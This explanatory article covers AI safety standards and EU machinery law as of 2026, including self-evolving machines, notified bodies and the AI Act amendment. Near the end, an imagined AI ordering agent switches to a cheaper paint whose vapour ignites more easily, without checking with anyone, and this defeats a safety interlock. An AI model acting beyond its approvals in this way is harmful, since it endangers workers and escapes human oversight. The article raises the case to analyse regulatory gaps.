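TR 5469 is only informative, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to change this. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part of TS 22440 will set requirements for developers to use together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. This should help, because the two communities use even the word "validation" differently. In machine learning it usually means checking progress during training, while in functional safety it means showing that the finished system does what the users need.

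The series was still in draft in 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of its third part, which gives worked examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. Committee drafts can still change substantially, so the series looks unlikely to be complete before 2027. For now, a factory that wants an AI camera to protect people would be wise to rely on a certified scanner or light curtain for the safety function and use the camera only to trigger additional stops of the robot.

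The third edition of IEC 61508 will replace the 2010 edition. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting on the final draft of the first part closed on 13 November 2026. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, publication is expected in early 2027. The standard's committee has also been reviewing the table row on AI and fault correction in line with the AI committee's work.

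Some other changes concern evidence from past use. The new edition revises the annex on "proven in use" software, with new explanations and examples, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* adds that the software part will absorb an earlier specification on reusing existing software in safety functions. These changes should help the owner of a conventional program that has run unchanged for years, but they will do less for a model retrained every few months, because each new version starts with no operating record.

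## European law on machines that use AI

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but a new machine has to meet legal safety requirements before anyone may sell or use it in the European Union. From 20 January 2027, those requirements come from the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a directive from 2006. Most of its provisions apply to every machine, and only a few concern AI.

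The Regulation applies from 20 January, a date the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected from the 14 January first printed in the EU's official journal. The directive applies until the day before, so there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers. Machines that reached the market earlier remain legal, so many plants will use machines built to the old rules for years.

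### Limits on a machine that learns

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) requires a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within its "defined task and movement space" and to let people correct it at any time. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may then change the machine's settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

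A robot might learn to save two seconds per cycle by swinging its arm across a walkway. It may do so only if the manufacturer included the walkway in the robot's movement space and assessed the danger. The assessment has to cover only changes in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee, but the robot must stay within its set task and movement space whatever it learns.

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that a machine needs to be safe, and to protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must record changes to its software, authorised or not, and the log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. These rules would be relevant to an attack like Triton, in which intruders reached a plant's safety controllers, but would do little about an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR),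 because the Regulation covers security only where it affects safety.

### Remote supervision and restarting

Self-driving robots must either stay in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. "Where relevant", they also need a supervisory function, which sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the robot or move it to a safe position. These actions are allowed only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working.

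A mobile robot must not run while its supervisory function is inactive. But the Regulation defines the function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch continuously, and it sets no time limit for responding to an alert. An on-call technician might therefore be enough, even one who is asleep when the alert arrives. The function would presumably become inactive if the network link failed, so a company that switched off its network, as JLR did, would also have to stop its mobile robots.

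For fixed machines, the person at each control position must be able to check that nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is inside. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get out or prevent the start. A warning is weak protection for someone whose arm is already trapped.

A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stop if this creates no hazard. Self-correction is therefore legal, but the manufacturer has to show that a restart can't injure someone who has gone in to clear the fault that caused the stop.

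### Who approves an AI safety system

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, declare that the machines comply and attach the CE mark. For some categories of machine they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

These categories include safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". They also include machines with such a system built in, although the notified body then has to assess only that system. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirms in draft minutes that a notified body must be involved here.

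Conventional devices for detecting people, such as light curtains, are on a less strict list. Their makers can approve them without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised as a way to meet the law. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision recognising standards under the new Regulation.

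### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. But most developers would train a person-detector and freeze it before installation, as ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety says they should for such uses.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that frozen models count as evolving because they evolved during training and the results show when the machine runs. The company sells assessments, so it would benefit from this reading, but the European Union's reasons for strict assessment support it. The preamble lists these as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen neural network is just as opaque as one that is still learning, and depends just as much on its training data. The preamble exempts software that can't learn or evolve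 and that is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", a description that fits a neural network poorly.

The opposing argument is that the law's wording excludes frozen models, because their behaviour doesn't evolve. If lawmakers had meant to include every machine-learning model, they could have written "using machine learning approaches" and left out "self-evolving behaviour". The exemption for software "incapable of learning or evolving" could also cover a model whose developers have switched learning off.

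The wide reading seems better, because the narrow one would leave the strict category almost empty. Few careful manufacturers would sell a safety detector that modifies itself on the factory floor. Still, a manufacturer could reasonably defend the narrow reading. The table shows the practical consequences of the choice for a person-detector on a mobile robot.

| Detector | Sold separately | Built in by the robot's maker |
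|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning | Notified body | Notified body, for the detector only |
| Frozen, on the wide reading | Notified body | Notified body, for the detector only |
| Frozen, on the narrow reading | Notified body, unless harmonised standards fully cover it | The maker assesses it |

For now, the maker of a detector sold separately would probably need a notified body under either reading of the law, because the standards for AI in safety functions are still drafts. If the detector is built into a robot, whether anyone independent has to examine it depends on which reading is correct.

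The Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation, but IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, warns that the draft chapters may still change. Even the finished guide won't bind the courts. A robot maker that wants to avoid a dispute over a frozen detector should therefore go to a notified body.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in certain products. Developers of these systems must manage the quality of their training data, test accuracy and robustness, allow for human oversight and keep logs. They must also monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents.

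Machinery used to be one of those products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's duties and give a consistent level of protection.

These additions "shall apply by 2 August 2028". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have two months to object after the Commission adopts the text, and can extend this by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt it by the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers would need the text much earlier, because they can't redesign and retest a detector in four months.

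Until the Commission recognises AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those it recognises under the AI Act. A machine that meets them will count as meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

The 2026 amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The new definition covers AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, AI meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function. Such AI could still qualify as a safety component if its failure would put someone in danger.

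But AI used as a safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires assessment by a third party, so the question about frozen models matters here too. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector built into an ordinary mobile robot wouldn't need assessment by a notified body. It therefore wouldn't be high-risk, and the requirements due in 2028 wouldn't apply to it.

### Duplicated duties or missing protection?

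Industry complained that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act imposed overlapping duties on the same machine. The maker of an AI safety camera, for example, would have had to analyse its risks under both laws and follow standards written for each. Mondaq reports that these products now have to comply only with the machinery rules. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a summary by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

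In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection until the Commission acts. It imagines a forklift whose emergency brake never engages because its AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, and nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC accepts that standards can help in the meantime, but says they can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain.

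The ETUC is right that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The amendment's preamble lists provisions that let a manufacturer combine its risk management and quality management under both laws. These provisions weaken industry's case, although one law is still simpler to follow than two.

The ETUC overstates what workers have lost so far, because the AI Act's duties for AI in machinery were not due to apply until August 2027. The amendment also postponed the duties for AI in other products, to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its new requirements no later than those products. The best reason to worry about the new arrangement is that the amendment has no automatic fallback, so if the Commission is late, other products will have binding AI duties and machinery won't.

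The ETUC also writes that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those of the AI Act. The criticism is fair on training data, bias and quality management. But the Regulation limits what a learning machine may do and requires independent assessment of some AI safety systems. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on a self-evolving system's safety decisions and to keep that data for a year.

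Those records might explain why the imagined forklift didn't brake, if its AI counts as self-evolving. But they exist only to show that the machine complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see them. The Commission could help workers by addressing this when it drafts the new requirements.

The current wording of the definition of "safety component" covers AI braking on a forklift, because the brake's purpose is to prevent injury. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) fears that a narrower definition could exclude such brakes. Even under the current wording, a brake could fall outside the high-risk rules if its model no longer learns, the forklift's maker built it in, and "self-evolving" is interpreted narrowly.

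### The law applied to one imagined plant

Suppose that in March 2027 a company opens a plant in Germany that paints metal panels overnight with nobody on the floor. A learned controller sets the speed of the line and the temperature of the drying oven. Mobile robots use AI cameras to detect people, and an AI agent orders paint and metal.

The process controller is part of a machine's control system, so the Machinery Regulation applies. If the controller retrains itself every week on data from the line, the limits on self-evolving behaviour apply too. Solvent vapour from the paint could explode in the oven, so a separate interlock cuts the heat when vapour builds up. The controller needs no assessment by a notified body, because the interlock performs the safety function. If the company removed the interlock and relied on the controller to keep vapour low, the controller would perform a safety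 function and would need that assessment.

The manufacturer of the line is responsible for meeting these rules. If the company buys an oven, a conveyor and spraying machines and connects them so that they work as a whole, the Regulation treats the result as one machine and the company as its manufacturer.

The Regulation doesn't protect production. The controller could ruin 5,000 panels in a night and still comply with the Regulation, as long as nobody was in danger.

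The robot maker is responsible for the person-detector. If "self-evolving" is read broadly, the maker needs a notified body even if the model is frozen. The maker also has to provide the supervisory function and prevent collisions and electrical hazards during automatic charging, such as the electrical hazard that caused Ocado's Andover fire.

The company may later retrain the detector on pictures from its own plant, which the robot maker had not planned for. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. A change counts as substantial only if it creates or increases a risk and also requires certain new protection, such as a guard or sensor that affects the safety control system.

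If the retrained model misses crouching people and the company has to wire in a laser scanner, the change probably counts. If reloading the old model would solve the problem, the company could argue that the change required no new protection. The definition fits physical alterations better than retraining, where the danger may come from the new model itself. Workplace law would still require the company, as an employer, to protect its maintenance workers.

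**The ordering agent** is outside the Machinery Regulation because it has no moving parts and performs no safety function. This would be true even if it failed to order paint and the plant stopped, as 14 Toyota plants did when an ordering system failed. The AI Act lists some uses as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, but buying paint isn't one of them. The company is responsible for the agent's orders mainly under contract law, and would normally have to pay for a purchase it had authorised the agent to make.

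If the company also let the agent change the speed of the line, the agent would become part of the machine's control system and the Regulation would apply.

An order can create a danger even without that permission. Suppose the agent switches to a cheaper paint whose vapour ignites at a lower concentration. The interlock's limit may now be too high, although nobody has touched the oven or its software. Workplace law requires employers to assess dangerous substances, but the Machinery Regulation doesn't require the agent to check with anyone before it changes the paint. The company should block the agent from ordering any material that a safety engineer hasn't approved.

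### Britain, the United States and China

Great Britain's machinery rules date from 2008 and follow the EU's old directive, so they have no category for self-evolving safety systems. An Act passed in 2025 allows ministers to align product rules with the EU's or diverge from them. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, describes the 2026 amendment as changing how AI-enabled machines will be assessed, without immediate new obligations for all machinery. Unless Great Britain updates its rules, a robot maker may need a notified body to sell an AI person-detector in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

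American federal law relies mainly on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and follow specific rules, such as those on lockout and machine guards. No federal standard specifically covers industrial robots, and companies generally don't need independent approval before selling one. A manufacturer's main legal risk is a lawsuit after an accident, like the one that Wanda Holbrook's widower brought against Prodomax. This lets companies introduce AI detectors sooner, but an independent expert might not examine a detector until after it has failed to detect someone.

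China's "AI plus manufacturing" plan, which its industry ministry and seven other government bodies issued in January 2026, is industrial policy rather than a law on machine safety. Its targets for 2027 include 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents and 500 typical uses of AI for other factories to copy. The number of agents measures how fast factories adopt AI, not how often the agents fail or whether anyone can stop them. A separate work-safety law sets employers' duties to protect workers.
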